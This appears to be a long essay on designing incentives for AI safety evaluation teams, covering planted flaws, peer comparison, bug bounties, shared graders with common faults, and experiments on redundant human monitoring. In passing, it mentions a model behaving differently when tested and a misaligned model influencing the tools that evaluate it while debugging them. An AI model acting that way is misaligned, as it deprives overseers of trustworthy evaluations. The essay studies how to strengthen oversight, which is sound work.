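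A screener who learns to spot such faults can score well without searching properly. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted images. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only about 82% of the others. That second figure is probably too low, because the raters had just spent an hour learning about artefacts, and they rated only 14% of the images as artificial in general. The ratings also don't measure how often a screener on duty recognises a planted image.

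A planted flaw in an AI model might be easier to recognise than a natural one. The altered model may arrive outside the usual release schedule, or the extra training that created the flaw may have changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. A team that recognises the planted flaw can report it, collect the reward and stop. Management would then think the team was diligent even though it had hardly looked for other flaws.

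Management also needs many plants to measure diligence precisely. A team that finds 14 of 20 has an estimated diligence of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the team finds 70 of 100, the interval is still 60% to 78%. A developer is unlikely to doctor 100 models for each team, but it could hide many smaller defects in the transcripts or task results that a team reviews.

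Software engineers call a similar practice error seeding. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, apply it to bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its software. In their model, each outsider decides whether to search, and each searcher has some chance of finding each bug. A prize for finding a real bug is a weak incentive because the bug may not exist. If it exists with a probability of 20% and a lone searcher would find it 30% of the time, a prize of 100 has an expected value of only 6. An artificial bug certainly exists, and the company can make it easy to find, so the same prize is worth up to 100. Gersbach and colleagues prove that a company never needs more than one artificial bug, and that inserting one helps most when real bugs are likely, when finding them is very valuable, or when the prize budget is small.

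Planting flaws could help with evaluators who have seen so many clean reports that they no longer expect to find anything. But this model assumes that anyone who searches looks for every flaw at once. A real team might find an easy planted flaw on the first morning and stop searching, so a developer that wants its teams to continue needs to plant flaws that take as long to find as the ones it worries about.

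### Comparing the teams' reports

When management doesn't know the right answer, it can compare one team's report with another's. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) contrasts two ways to reward people for their judgments. Spot-checking compares a few of their reports with known answers, while peer prediction rewards reports for how well they correlate with other people's. Peer prediction can save a good deal of money when known answers are expensive, such as when only a specialist can supply them.

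Paying safety evaluation teams simply for agreeing would be a mistake. If one model in five has a flaw and two teams each catch it 70% of the time, their reports agree on 91.6% of models, but two teams that do no work and report every model as clean agree on all of them. A team that does this still agrees with a diligent team on 86% of models. Doing the work raises that rate by less than six percentage points, so the bonus for agreement would have to be about 18 times the cost of the effort to make the work worthwhile.

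Management could instead pay only when both teams report the same flaw. This removes the reward for two clean reports, but a team that expects the other to do nothing still has no reason to work. Combining peer comparison with spot checks doesn't necessarily help either. According to *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), a simple scheme that uses spot checks and ignores other people's reports needs fewer checks than the known combined schemes. Under the simple scheme, honest work is the best choice whatever others do. The combined schemes also have to ensure that people don't do better by all being lazy in the same way.

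In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) look for rewards that make working the only reasonable choice. They imagine research tasks arranged along a line. Each task has one of two possible answers, and neighbouring tasks tend to have the same one. The project leader knows the answer at one end of the line. A researcher learns the answer to her own task if she works and can only guess if she shirks. The leader cannot check the researchers' answers directly, but can pay a bonus when two neighbouring answers match.

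The cheapest contract of this kind forms a chain. The leader uses their own knowledge to check the nearest researcher, then uses that researcher's report to check the next one, and so on. For example, suppose two tasks lie 40% and 80% of the way along the line, and the answer is randomly redrawn an average of once along its full length. Comparing both researchers directly with the leader costs 5.7 times one researcher's cost of effort, while the chain costs 5.0 times. Letting each researcher's report also affect the other's pay would lower this to 4.6, but then both may shirk, because if one only guesses, the other gains too little from working. A head of safety with a background in cybersecurity might thus check the hacking evaluations herself and use that team's results to check related work. A drawback of the chain is that it encourages leaders to assign tasks close to what they already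 know.

Secret assignments can avoid this. The leader usually gives researchers different tasks, but occasionally she secretly gives two of them the same task and pays a large bonus if their answers match. Researchers don't know when someone else has the same task, so they have a reason to do each one properly. If the leader does this one time in ten, the bonus has to be about 40 times the cost of effort, though she rarely pays it. Ichihashi and colleagues note that the method may fail if the leader can't afford such bonuses, if researchers dislike risk, or if shared equipment or a common schedule reveals the assignments. They leave out collusion, and warn that a researcher might bribe the person checking her.

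In their model, both answers are equally likely, so a shirker's guess matches a correct answer only half the time. Their numbers would be less favourable for safety tests, where evaluators who haven't looked can report that an AI model is clean and usually be right.

Management can also wait for later evidence and reward the reports that it confirms. Strulovici (2020) shows in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* that this can work if the evidence never runs out, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can check again. It fails if the evidence is limited and nobody cares about the truth for its own sake. For instance, an athlete's blood is stored in two samples. The laboratory that tests the second has no reason to be honest, because no one can contradict it. The first laboratory then knows that the second result won't depend on the truth, so it has no reason to be honest either.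 Strulovici proves that the same problem arises with a thousand samples.

A developer can keep a copy of the model and repeat most tests as often as it likes, but this only helps if it actually repeats some of them. Tests with human participants are harder to repeat, because someone who has already learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure can't take part again as a novice.

Rewarding only unique finds encourages teams to look where others have not, which reduces duplicate work. But it makes the teams' efforts more like substitutes and gives them no reason to share a promising lead. Two teams could also agree to divide the flaws they have both found, so that each collects the reward for half of them.

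### Estimating what both teams missed

Overlap between reports can also show how many flaws the teams have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry marks. Suppose a model has N flaws, team A finds a share a of them and team B independently finds a share b. Then A finds aN flaws, B finds bN, and they have abN in common. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N.

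If team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and both find 10 of the same ones, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain. The overlap also gives an estimate of each team's diligence. B found 10 of A's 20 flaws, which suggests a diligence of 50%, while A found 10 of B's 15, or 67%.

The estimate is too optimistic when both teams tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, half easy and half hard as in the earlier example, so that each team finds 70 and the two together find 85. They share about 55, so the formula gives a total of 89, which implies that they missed only 4 flaws when they actually missed 15. The error can be much larger if their shared methods cannot detect some flaws, because those flaws change neither the number each team finds nor the overlap.

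When teams deliberately search in different places, their finds overlap little and the estimate comes out too high. Small counts also make the estimate less reliable. If only 8 of the flaws in the first example had coincided, the estimated total would have been 37.5. The method cannot be used when all three teams report a clean model, because there are no finds to compare. In that case, planted flaws can take the place of the marked fish. If a team finds 14 of 20 planted flaws and 21 real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is 30, again assuming that both kinds are equally hard to find.

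The method works best if nobody's pay depends on it. If management rewards teams for finding the same flaws as others, teams can exchange lists to earn the reward. If B copies five more flaws from A, B's apparent diligence rises from 50% to 75% and the estimated total falls from 30 to about 27, without any further testing. Management must also decide when two reports describe the same flaw, since many different prompts may exploit one weakness.

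### Bounties, contests and work that is hard to count

Rewards for proven findings can change where people look. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's decision in July 2024 to raise its posted rewards for outside researchers, by as much as 200% for the most serious bugs. The main data cover 957 bugs reported between January 2023 and December 2024. After the change, Google received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of 37%, but the evidence that the new rewards caused this overall rise is inconclusive. The effect on high-value bugs was clearer. Experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets, and a few highly productive newcomers joined.

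Other large companies had not raised their rewards, so some of this effort may have come from their programmes. A developer that pays one team more could similarly draw its best evaluators away from another. But the researchers in Google's programme are free to choose when and for whom they work, so they probably respond more strongly to rewards than salaried staff do.

Google wanted researchers to concentrate on the bugs that paid most, but inside an AI developer, the flaws that are easiest to reward may not be the most dangerous. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task, rewarding it draws effort away from the others. The employer may then do best to offer a small bonus or none, even if a bonus would improve work on the measurable task.

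For example, a team might have ten days to divide between running countable tests and open-ended search for problems that nobody has thought of. The first day on either kind of work is worth 10 to the team, the second 9, and so on, because each day is slightly less interesting than the last. Without a bonus, the team spends five days on each. If management pays 4 for each day's worth of countable findings, the team spends seven days on countable tests and three on open-ended search. At a bonus of 10, it stops open-ended search altogether. The number of countable findings rises with the bonus, so management may believe the scheme is working.

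Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. One evaluation team could earn bonuses for breaking a list of known safeguards, while another receives a flat salary to look for unexpected problems. The second team would then have no bonus work to draw time away from its search, but management still couldn't observe how hard it was searching. To sustain that effort, management would have to rely on planted flaws or the team's own interest in the work.

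Contests link the teams more directly. In a standard model, each team's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total effort. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, two teams each put in 25 units. If team 2's cost doubles, its effort falls to 11.1, and team 1's falls to 22.2 because its opponent is now easier to beat. Teams that fear being shown up respond to each other's costs in much the same way. A contest between very unequal teams may therefore produce little effort even from the stronger one.

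### Choosing the number of teams

So far we have assumed a fixed number of teams, but management can change it together with their rewards. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyses a group of identical AI agents that respond to rewards. The designer sees only a noisy measure of their total output, and the noise increases faster than the number of agents. Because the agents dislike uncertain pay, the designer has to compensate them for the noise, which makes strong bonuses expensive in a large group.

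Ray finds that the best group size falls when measurement becomes noisier, when effort becomes more burdensome or when the agents dislike risk more. If the designer adjusts the size, bonuses need to change less, and they stay constant only if the variance of the noise follows a power of the group's size. Suppose the variance grows with the square of the number of agents, and the best size is initially ten, with each agent's bonus equal to half the value of extra output. If the variance then quadruples at every group size, the designer should cut the group to five and keep the same bonus. If the size had to stay at ten, the bonus would have to fall to a fifth of the value of extra output.

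This suggests that a developer that can hardly tell good work from bad would do better with fewer evaluation teams. But Ray's basic model adds up the agents' outputs, so finding the same flaw twice would count double, and each agent's best effort doesn't depend on how hard the others work. The model therefore leaves out the free-riding that arises when several teams look for the same flaw.

The two-team model includes a reward for finding planted flaws. A single team with a stake of 0.2, a cost of 2 and an expected reward of 0.8 chooses a diligence of 0.50, which means it catches 50% of flaws. If management adds a second team and halves the reward for each, both choose 0.27, and together they catch only 47%. If management instead offers each team 0.57, the expected total payout is the same as with the single team, and the two catch 58%. Whether the extra 8 percentage points justify a second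 set of salaries depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

### False alarms, retaliation and motivation

Strong rewards for finding flaws can produce too many reports. Even in Google's programme, where company engineers assess every submission, most reports don't lead to a confirmed bug. False alarms take up the time of the people who fix problems, and managers who see many of them may start to ignore real findings, which lowers the value of searching. Paying only for reproducible flaws reduces the problem, as does Google's practice of lowering rewards for poor reports. But a strict standard of proof may discourage a team from raising an early suspicion that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Teams probably need a way to report such suspicions without being paid for them or punished for being wrong.

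Evaluators may also stay silent to avoid retaliation. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a manager who relies on a monitor's reports about someone who can retaliate against the monitor. If the manager steps in only after a bad report, that person can infer who complained. At an AI developer, a product group trying to meet its release date might pressure an evaluator this way. Management could make the inference harder by ordering extra tests on some models regardless of what evaluators report.

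Another objection is that bonuses and secret tests may damage the motivation of people who already care about the work. Innovation Growth Lab summarises a 2002 field experiment in which Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor varied how closely an employer monitored staff who made telephone calls. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring fell, but a substantial proportion did not. Those who cheated more tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. This supports some monitoring, since management can't tell in advance who will slacken. It also suggests that a scheme that makes evaluators feel mistreated could increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent, although the experiment did not test planted flaws or bonuses.

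Management can reduce this risk by telling teams that it plants flaws, without saying where, and by using the results to train evaluators before using them to set pay. Motivated evaluators may welcome the tests. They seldom learn whether a clean report was correct, and a planted flaw shows them what they missed before anyone gets hurt.

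## How shared evaluation infrastructure changes the incentives

In the models so far, the difficulty of searching was set separately for each team, as if each had built its own tools. A developer is more likely to build its test environments, task sets and automated graders once and give them to every team. Shared tools make searching easier, which usually raises diligence, but a single fault in them can make every team miss the same problems, which lowers diligence. Teams may also see each other's results and logs, which can raise or lower effort. Somebody also has to check the tools, and each team would rather leave that job to another.

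The two-team model can give rough estimates of the size of these effects. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the costs or fault rates at an AI developer.

### Cheaper searching

Two teams that each gain 1 from a catch and have a cost of 2 choose a diligence of 0.333 and together catch 0.556 of the flaws. Suppose shared tools halve both costs to 1. Each team now stops where 1 − e₂ = e₁, so both choose 0.50 and together they catch 0.75. (At a cost of exactly 1, any two efforts that add up to 1 satisfy both conditions, but two identical teams have no obvious reason to settle on an uneven split.)

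The saving may reach only one team. A platform that runs thousands of automated tasks overnight does little for a red team that improvises each prompt. If team 2's cost falls from 2 to 1.5 and team 1's stays at 2, team 2 raises its diligence from 0.333 to 0.50. Team 1 lowers its own from 0.333 to 0.25 because team 2 is now more likely to find the flaw. Together they catch 62.5% of the flaws, nearly as many as the 64% they would catch if both received the saving. The model assumes that both teams can find the same flaws. If team 1's improvising finds flaws that the automated tasks can't, the developer loses more than these figures show.

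Teams that fear being shown up respond in the opposite way. With the rewards used earlier for such teams, the same saving for team 2 raises team 1's diligence from 0.286 to 0.318.

A shared platform may strengthen both reactions. The students in Healy and Pate's study responded to a partner's costs only when they knew what those costs were, and teams that use the same tools have a good idea of how much work the tools save.

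The effect also depends on which part of the work the shared infrastructure speeds up. If every team would have run the standard 500 tasks anyway, running them faster saves time but doesn't make the next step, such as working out why the model refused, any easier. A team that wants to use its full three weeks may spend the saved days on further search, while one that would rather be doing something else will finish earlier.

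### A fault that blinds every team

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate checks at once, such as the faulty grader at the invented developer. Let r be the probability that a fault like this blinds both teams. Diligence then pays only when the tools work, so team 1 stops at

(1 − r) · B(1 − e₂) = c₁·e₁

With B = 1, costs of 1 and r = 0.3, each team chooses 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.412. When the tools work, the two teams together catch 1 − 0.588² = 0.654 of the flaws. The tools work 70% of the time, so the overall share caught is 0.7 × 0.654 = 0.458, which is worse than the 0.556 the teams caught with separate tools at twice the cost. The break-even point is near r = 0.20, where the share caught is 0.553.

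The teams catch 0.292 less than they would with fault-free shared tools. If they had kept their diligence at 0.50, the fault would have reduced what they catch by only 0.225. The other 0.067 is lost because they trust the tools less and so work less. Teams that don't know about the fault therefore catch more, 0.525, but management will then read too much into their clean reports. Distrust also does harm when the tools are sound. If both teams wrongly believe that the tools fail 30% of the time, they catch 0.654 instead of 0.75.

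The comparison unfairly favors separate tools because it assumes they never fail. If each team's own tools also fail 30% of the time, independently of the other team's, and still cost 2, each team chooses a diligence of 0.281 and their combined catch rate is only 0.355. Under these assumptions, separate tools outperform the faulty shared ones only if the separate tools fail less than about 15% of the time.

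Independent tools also directly increase each team's incentive to work, because its search can still make a difference when the other team's tools have failed. With costs of 1 and two tool sets that each fail 30% of the time, the teams choose a diligence of 0.470, compared with 0.412 when they share one set.

Engineers have long estimated how often redundant equipment fails together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the usual measure, the beta factor, as the fraction of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. Typical values are about 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. For control systems in nuclear power plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scoring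 method in which the worst score in every category gives a beta factor of 30%.

These percentages measure the fraction of failures that are shared, not how often failures happen, so they are not estimates of r. Two evaluation teams that run the same copy of a grader are in a worse position than any of this equipment. Every fault in the grader affects both teams, so r is the grader's entire fault rate.

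In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much can depend on whether safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion times when their failures are independent, but one time in ten when they are perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. They discuss ways to make AI systems behave safely, not evaluations, but the same arithmetic applies to evaluations.

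Shared tools can make a second team's search less useful even if they don't hide any problem completely. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove that when testers apply the same fault-finding method to a program twice, the two runs together miss more faults than you would expect if you treated their misses as independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. A fault that the first run misses is probably one that the method is bad at finding, so the second run will probably miss it too.

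In the earlier example with easy and hard flaws, each team catches 95% of the half that is easy for it and 45% of the other half. A second team with the same tools catches only 49% of what the first missed, compared with 70% if the teams' errors were independent. If the second team instead uses tools that make the first team's hard flaws easy and its easy flaws hard, it catches 91% of what the first missed, and together they catch 97% of all flaws. Littlewood and colleagues think this better-than-independent result is more plausible for different ways of finding faults than for separately written programs, which tend to fail on the same inputs.

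Faults in shared infrastructure also make it harder to hold teams responsible. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) models a principal who is willing to punish only a limited number of agents at once. If a new technology applies to more agents than that, the threat of punishment no longer makes them work. An AI developer with three evaluation teams could have this problem if all three missed a flaw and blamed the grader they share. Management would find it hard to discipline all of them, and harder still to show that a careful team would have noticed.

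If two teams use the same broken grader, neither can embarrass the other by catching a flaw that the grader misses. With costs of 2, a 30% chance of a shared fault reduces diligence by 38% (from 0.286 to 0.177) in teams that fear being shown up, and by 22% (from 0.333 to 0.259) in teams that simply want the flaw caught. The first drop is larger because when one fearful team relaxes, the other has less to fear and relaxes further.

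### Visible results and the order of work

On a shared platform, one team can often look up what another has found. Suppose a model has a serious flaw with a probability of 0.30, and team 1, which catches half of such flaws, reports that it found nothing. The probability that the flaw is there falls to

(0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70) = 0.176

Seeing a clean result from team 1 gives team 2 more reason to search than it would have if both teams searched at the same time, even though the result makes a flaw less likely. In a simultaneous search, a unit of diligence by team 2 yields an expected 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 of a catch, because the flaw has to exist and team 1 has to miss it. After a clean result, the yield rises to 0.176, because team 2 knows that team 1 hasn't already found the flaw. If team 1 does find the flaw, the yield is zero and team 2 can move on. The average is still 0.15, but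 team 2 can save its effort for the models where it is useful.

After reading a clean report, team 2 is more likely to compare 0.176 with the original 0.30 than with the return from a simultaneous search. The return also depends on how careful team 2 thinks team 1 was. It is 0.278 after a clean report if team 2 believes that team 1 catches 10% of flaws, but only 0.041 if it believes that team 1 catches 90%. A careless team with a good reputation can therefore miss a flaw and also persuade the next team not to look for it. If both teams use the same tools, the return falls further because any remaining flaw is probably one that the tools are bad at revealing.

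The first team may also work less because it knows another will follow. With B = 1 and costs of 2 again, the first team chooses an effort of 0.310 and the second chooses 0.380 after a clean result. Together they catch 0.572 of the flaws, slightly more than the 0.556 they would catch by searching at the same time. The second team also saves its effort whenever the first finds the flaw.

In this model, the improvement from sharing results disappears if the second team can also see how hard the first one worked, because the first can then leave most of the work to the second. The first team's best choice of effort falls to about 0.10, and the share caught falls to 0.52.

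Varian shows that when teams can see each other's effort, the team with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should start. In his total-effort case, suppose that team A, working alone, would search until 25% of flaws remained, and team B until 50% remained. If B starts, it does nothing, and A brings the share down to 25%. If A starts, it leaves the work to B, which stops at 50%. Many managers would probably let the strongest team start, which produces the worse result.

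Visible results have a different effect when the teams' tasks build on each other. In *Double-edged transparency in teams*, Bag and Pepito (2011) find that in such projects, news of early success encourages other members, while a lack of success discourages them. Disclosing everyone's progress or keeping it all secret can therefore be better, depending on the project. For instance, if the platform shows that a red team has failed to break a model's safeguards after two weeks, a team waiting to measure what the model can do without those safeguards may stop preparing.

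### What logs reveal about effort

A shared platform also keeps logs, so management can observe some of the effort that used to be hidden. In the invented case at the start, the third team's report looked like the others, but its log would have looked different, with one command and one opened file. Teams that know management reads the logs have a reason to do at least the work that the logs record.

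However, the logs mostly count runs and coverage. To find a flaw, a team usually needs a test that triggers it and a person who recognises it in the output. Suppose a team's tests trigger 80% of flaws and its members recognise 60% of those, so it catches 48%. If management praises teams for coverage, the team might run enough tests to trigger every flaw but read the output so hurriedly that it recognises only 30%. It then catches 30% of flaws, even though its logged coverage has risen. This is the problem of the worker with several tasks again, and shared tools can make it worse by making runs and coverage so easy to increase.

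Better records would show which transcripts somebody opened, for how long, and whether each new prompt responded to the model's last answer. A determined team could fake these records too, but that would take almost as much time as reading the transcripts. Logs can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the archives of one public leaderboard recorded some of the grader's actions as those of the AI agent under test.

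Management has to decide whether the other teams may also read the logs. Economic models give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about how efforts combine. *Peer transparency in teams* (Bag and Pepito, 2012) finds that when efforts are complements, letting workers see each other's effort removes the bad outcome in which everyone does little because they expect the others to do little, but when efforts are substitutes, this visibility makes no difference.

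A later model by Bag and Pepito (2016) is less favourable to making effort visible. People work over two periods, and the model compares what happens when they can and cannot see what the others did in the first. If more effort brings each person diminishing benefits at a rising cost, both individual and total effort are strictly lower when effort is visible. The two-team model has a similar cost curve, so this result probably applies better to teams that all look for the same flaw. Earlier work by Mohnen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for people who dislike contributing more or less than their peers, which may describe some evaluation teams.

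*Transparency and incentives among peers* looks at the same question from the employer's side. When workers' efforts are complements, the more they can see of each other's effort, the less the employer has to pay to motivate them. Substitution between their efforts limits this saving.

A developer could respond by letting management read the logs throughout and opening them to the other teams only after everyone has reported. The teams could still learn from each other's methods, but none could push the work onto others by letting them see that it was idle. However, two teams may waste a week on the same broken test before either learns that the other has the same problem.

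### Who checks the tools

Checking the shared tools is itself a joint task, so each team can hope that another will do it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everybody needs but nobody has enough incentive to build alone. The paper is about many organisations, but teams within one developer face a similar problem. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) observes that every test run uses the grader but nobody tests it. People treat the grader as the definition of success, so they do not think of it as software that could have bugs.

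The common-fault example shows why a team might not check the shared tools. With costs of 1 and no fault, each team's gain from catches minus its effort is 0.625. A 30% chance of a fault lowers this to 0.373, so removing the fault is worth 0.252 to each team and 0.504 to both together. If a full check of the tools costs 0.3, neither team will do it alone, although together they would gain from it.

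If the check takes an effort of only 0.2, each team would do it if it were sure that the other wouldn't. This is the volunteer's dilemma that Healy and Pate studied. One team may take on the job. But if both decide at random, as in the game's other equilibrium, each checks 21% of the time, and nobody checks 63% of the time.

Checking shared evaluation code need not take much work. Liu found four errors in the code behind two well-maintained leaderboards in a few days, using only public files and without running any AI model. None of the errors had produced an error message or an implausible score, so people who only read the scores had no reason to look. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have even less reason to look. If a broken grader raises a false alarm, the product group will complain and somebody will investigate. Faults that hide flaws will tend to last longer, because they produce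 the clean report everyone was hoping for.

One advantage of sharing is that more people use the tools and can compare results. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes four tasks in which an event needed for grading never occurred. Every model failed them for the same reason, whatever software surrounded it, so the reviewers could tell that the environment was at fault. A safety team might miss this clue, though, because it would also expect every model to fail if none were dangerous yet.

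When a team spends time repairing shared tools, it has less time to test models with them. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) examines this trade-off in a model where people secretly choose how much to work on a technology they all share. The better the technology is, the more they give up by improving it instead of using it. Small improvements can leave everyone worse off, because people then put much less effort into further ones. Similarly, evaluation teams might put much less effort into improving a grader after a patch fixes its most annoying fault but leaves the dangerous ones in place.

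AI developers have also begun to use their models for some of this maintenance. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reports that it used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure under time pressure. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk in that case, but warns that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. AI assistance makes repairs easier, so more of them will get done. But people may check the repairs less carefully, and a mistake in a shared tool affects every team that relies on it.

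### A platform team, a rota or a second tool set

The following table compares several arrangements in the two-team model. It leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the tools.

| Arrangement | Cost of searching | Chance of a fault | Each team's diligence | Share of flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools, unchecked | 1 | 30%, common to both | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| Shared tools with a good platform team | 1 | 10%, common to both | 0.474 | 0.651 |
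| Two tool sets | 1 | 30% each, independent | 0.470 | 0.550 |
| Two tool sets that are harder to use | 1.5 | 30% each, independent | 0.352 | 0.432 |

A dedicated platform team makes it clear whose job it is to check the tools. In the table, it cuts the chance of a fault from 30% to 10%, which also encourages the evaluation teams to work harder. Cutting the chance to about 20% would match the performance of two independent tool sets at the same cost.

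The platform team's effort is partly hidden. Its colleagues notice at once when the tools are slow but may never notice a fault that hides flaws, so the team has a reason to favour speed over correctness. Management can test the team by planting defects in its tools, much as it tests evaluators with planted flaws. Chen inserted seven kinds of defect into graders and ran a set of checks to see which ones they would detect. Some checks used known answers, such as requiring the grader to fail a run that accomplished nothing and pass the reference solution. The checks caught every kind of defect and 54 of 57 detectable combinations of defect and test system, and raised no false alarm on the repaired grader. The method did not transfer to a second, independently built benchmark, so a platform team would probably need to adapt it for each new test environment.

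Rotating duty needs no extra team, and the people doing the checks know what the tests are for. It suits short tasks with a clear result, such as running a model known to be dangerous through the tests before each release. It suits large repairs less well, because a team that finds a serious fault in the last week of its turn can leave it to the next team, which has its own deadline and may do the same. Management could discourage this by recording which version of the tools introduced each fault and who was on duty when it was found.

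A second tool set protects against shared faults, but only if it doesn't make searching much harder. When every tool set fails 30% of the time, two sets beat one as long as they increase the effort needed to search by less than about 37%. Having two sets also lets the teams compare results. According to Batzner and colleagues, the language model LLaMA 65B had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, and the difference came from the evaluation software. Two teams using the same program would have agreed and missed the problem.

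Separate tools are not necessarily independent. Littlewood and colleagues cite experiments in which separately written programs still tended to fail together. Two graders may well do the same if they rely on the same AI model or if the same AI assistant helped to write them.

A developer can also share only the expensive parts of the infrastructure. For example, teams could use the same computers but store their files separately. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that shared storage let edits made under one experimental condition appear in the evaluation of another, until the researchers gave each job its own storage. A small additional check can also prevent a large error. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a simple rule for extracting a model's answers produced errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, but these did not affect the main results because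 the software also checked that each answer was one of the permitted options.

Graders are a good candidate for partial separation, since a second one can mark a sample of the same transcripts. Suppose the shared grader wrongly marks 20 successful attacks as harmless, and a different grader, or a person, re-marks a random tenth of the transcripts. The sample will include at least one of those attacks 88% of the time. With only one such attack, the chance is 10%, so catching rare flaws would still require a much larger sample or a full second marking.

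## Laboratory experiments on two people checking the same thing

The models predict that a team that only wants the flaw caught will put in less effort when another team is also searching for it. Psychologists have tested a similar prediction on people who check dials, documents and images in a laboratory, where a computer can record every click. Most of this work comes from one group at the Technical University of Berlin, so the results are easy to compare but depend heavily on that group's tasks and methods.

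Researchers long ago found social loafing outside checking tasks. People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they do it with others. To explain this, the psychologists Karau and Williams proposed in 1993 that people work on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their own effort to bring about a result they value. The two-team model has a similar condition, since extra diligence brings a benefit only if the other team misses the flaw. According to Cymek, loafing is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, the partner is good at the task, and the two contributions duplicate each other.

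### Two people watching one automatic system

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, operate a simulated chemical plant. The participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to exchange coolant, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings and compare them with it. They could also skip the check, in which case the next chamber soon appeared.

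Some participants did all of this alone. Others shared the monitoring with a partner, who sat behind a partition and checked the same diagnoses at the same time. The experimenters told the pairs that only their joint result counted, so a check by either partner was enough for both.

Over 48 minutes and 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125. The partners made about 169 checks between them, so 44 must have been duplicates. A pair did 50% more checking than one person alone but covered only 11% more diagnoses. Two people working independently, each as hard as the solo participants, would have covered about 137.

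The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. But with so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is safer to say the benefit was small than to say there was none.

The gap between the groups also grew with time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs were clearly ahead of individuals only at the start, and most of their advantage disappeared after the first eight minutes. The automatic system never made a mistake, so participants never saw a skipped check lead to a missed error. An evaluation team that sees one clean model after another is in a similar position for much longer than the experiment's 48 minutes.

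Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013) had already found that people with a partner checked less in similar tasks, but their solo participants checked so much that pairs had little room to do better. Two studies of aircraft crews found that two people caught no more autopilot failures than one, but neither measured how hard anyone looked.

### Telling people that they will hear how they did

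Cymek tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), again having participants check an automatic system alongside other work. Some participants worked alone and others in pairs. Some pairs expected the experimenters to evaluate only the team's performance, while others expected feedback on their individual performance after the session.

Partners who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the system's failures. Together, they did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, so a pair of them did better than one person. Expecting feedback was enough to improve their performance, since they were due to receive it only after the session and could not have learned from it while they worked.

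Conte and Jacobs (1997) reached a similar conclusion in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, using a routine error-checking task. People who felt accountable spent more time on the work and did it more accurately. Having a backup could strengthen or weaken this feeling, depending on the backup's status.

In the two-team model, individual feedback works much like the payments for planted flaws, because its effect does not shrink when the partner works harder. Experimenters can give this feedback easily because they know which failures occurred and have a record of every click. To do the same for evaluators, a head of safety first needs planted flaws or logs that show what each person examined.

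### Checking in sequence without seeing the first result

In many workplaces, two people check the same thing one after the other. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this in *Sequential Human Redundancy*, where participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Cymek reports that the blinded version of this experiment showed no loafing by either inspector. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same holds when people have only one task.

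The participants searched grainy images that imitated mammograms. They had to find the letter E, which stood in for a tumour, and ignore the letter F. Each image was blurry except where the participant moved a small sharpening window with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of the image each person uncovered and for how long. An E appeared in 32 of the 320 images. A frame around the images changed colour when participants were taking too long, but they could keep searching.

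In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors and 21 believed they were the second. The computers were not connected, but to make it seem that they were, participants had to log in together with a supposed partner, and an icon flashed occasionally as if files were arriving. Cymek later combined the results of first and second inspectors to see how they would have performed as pairs.

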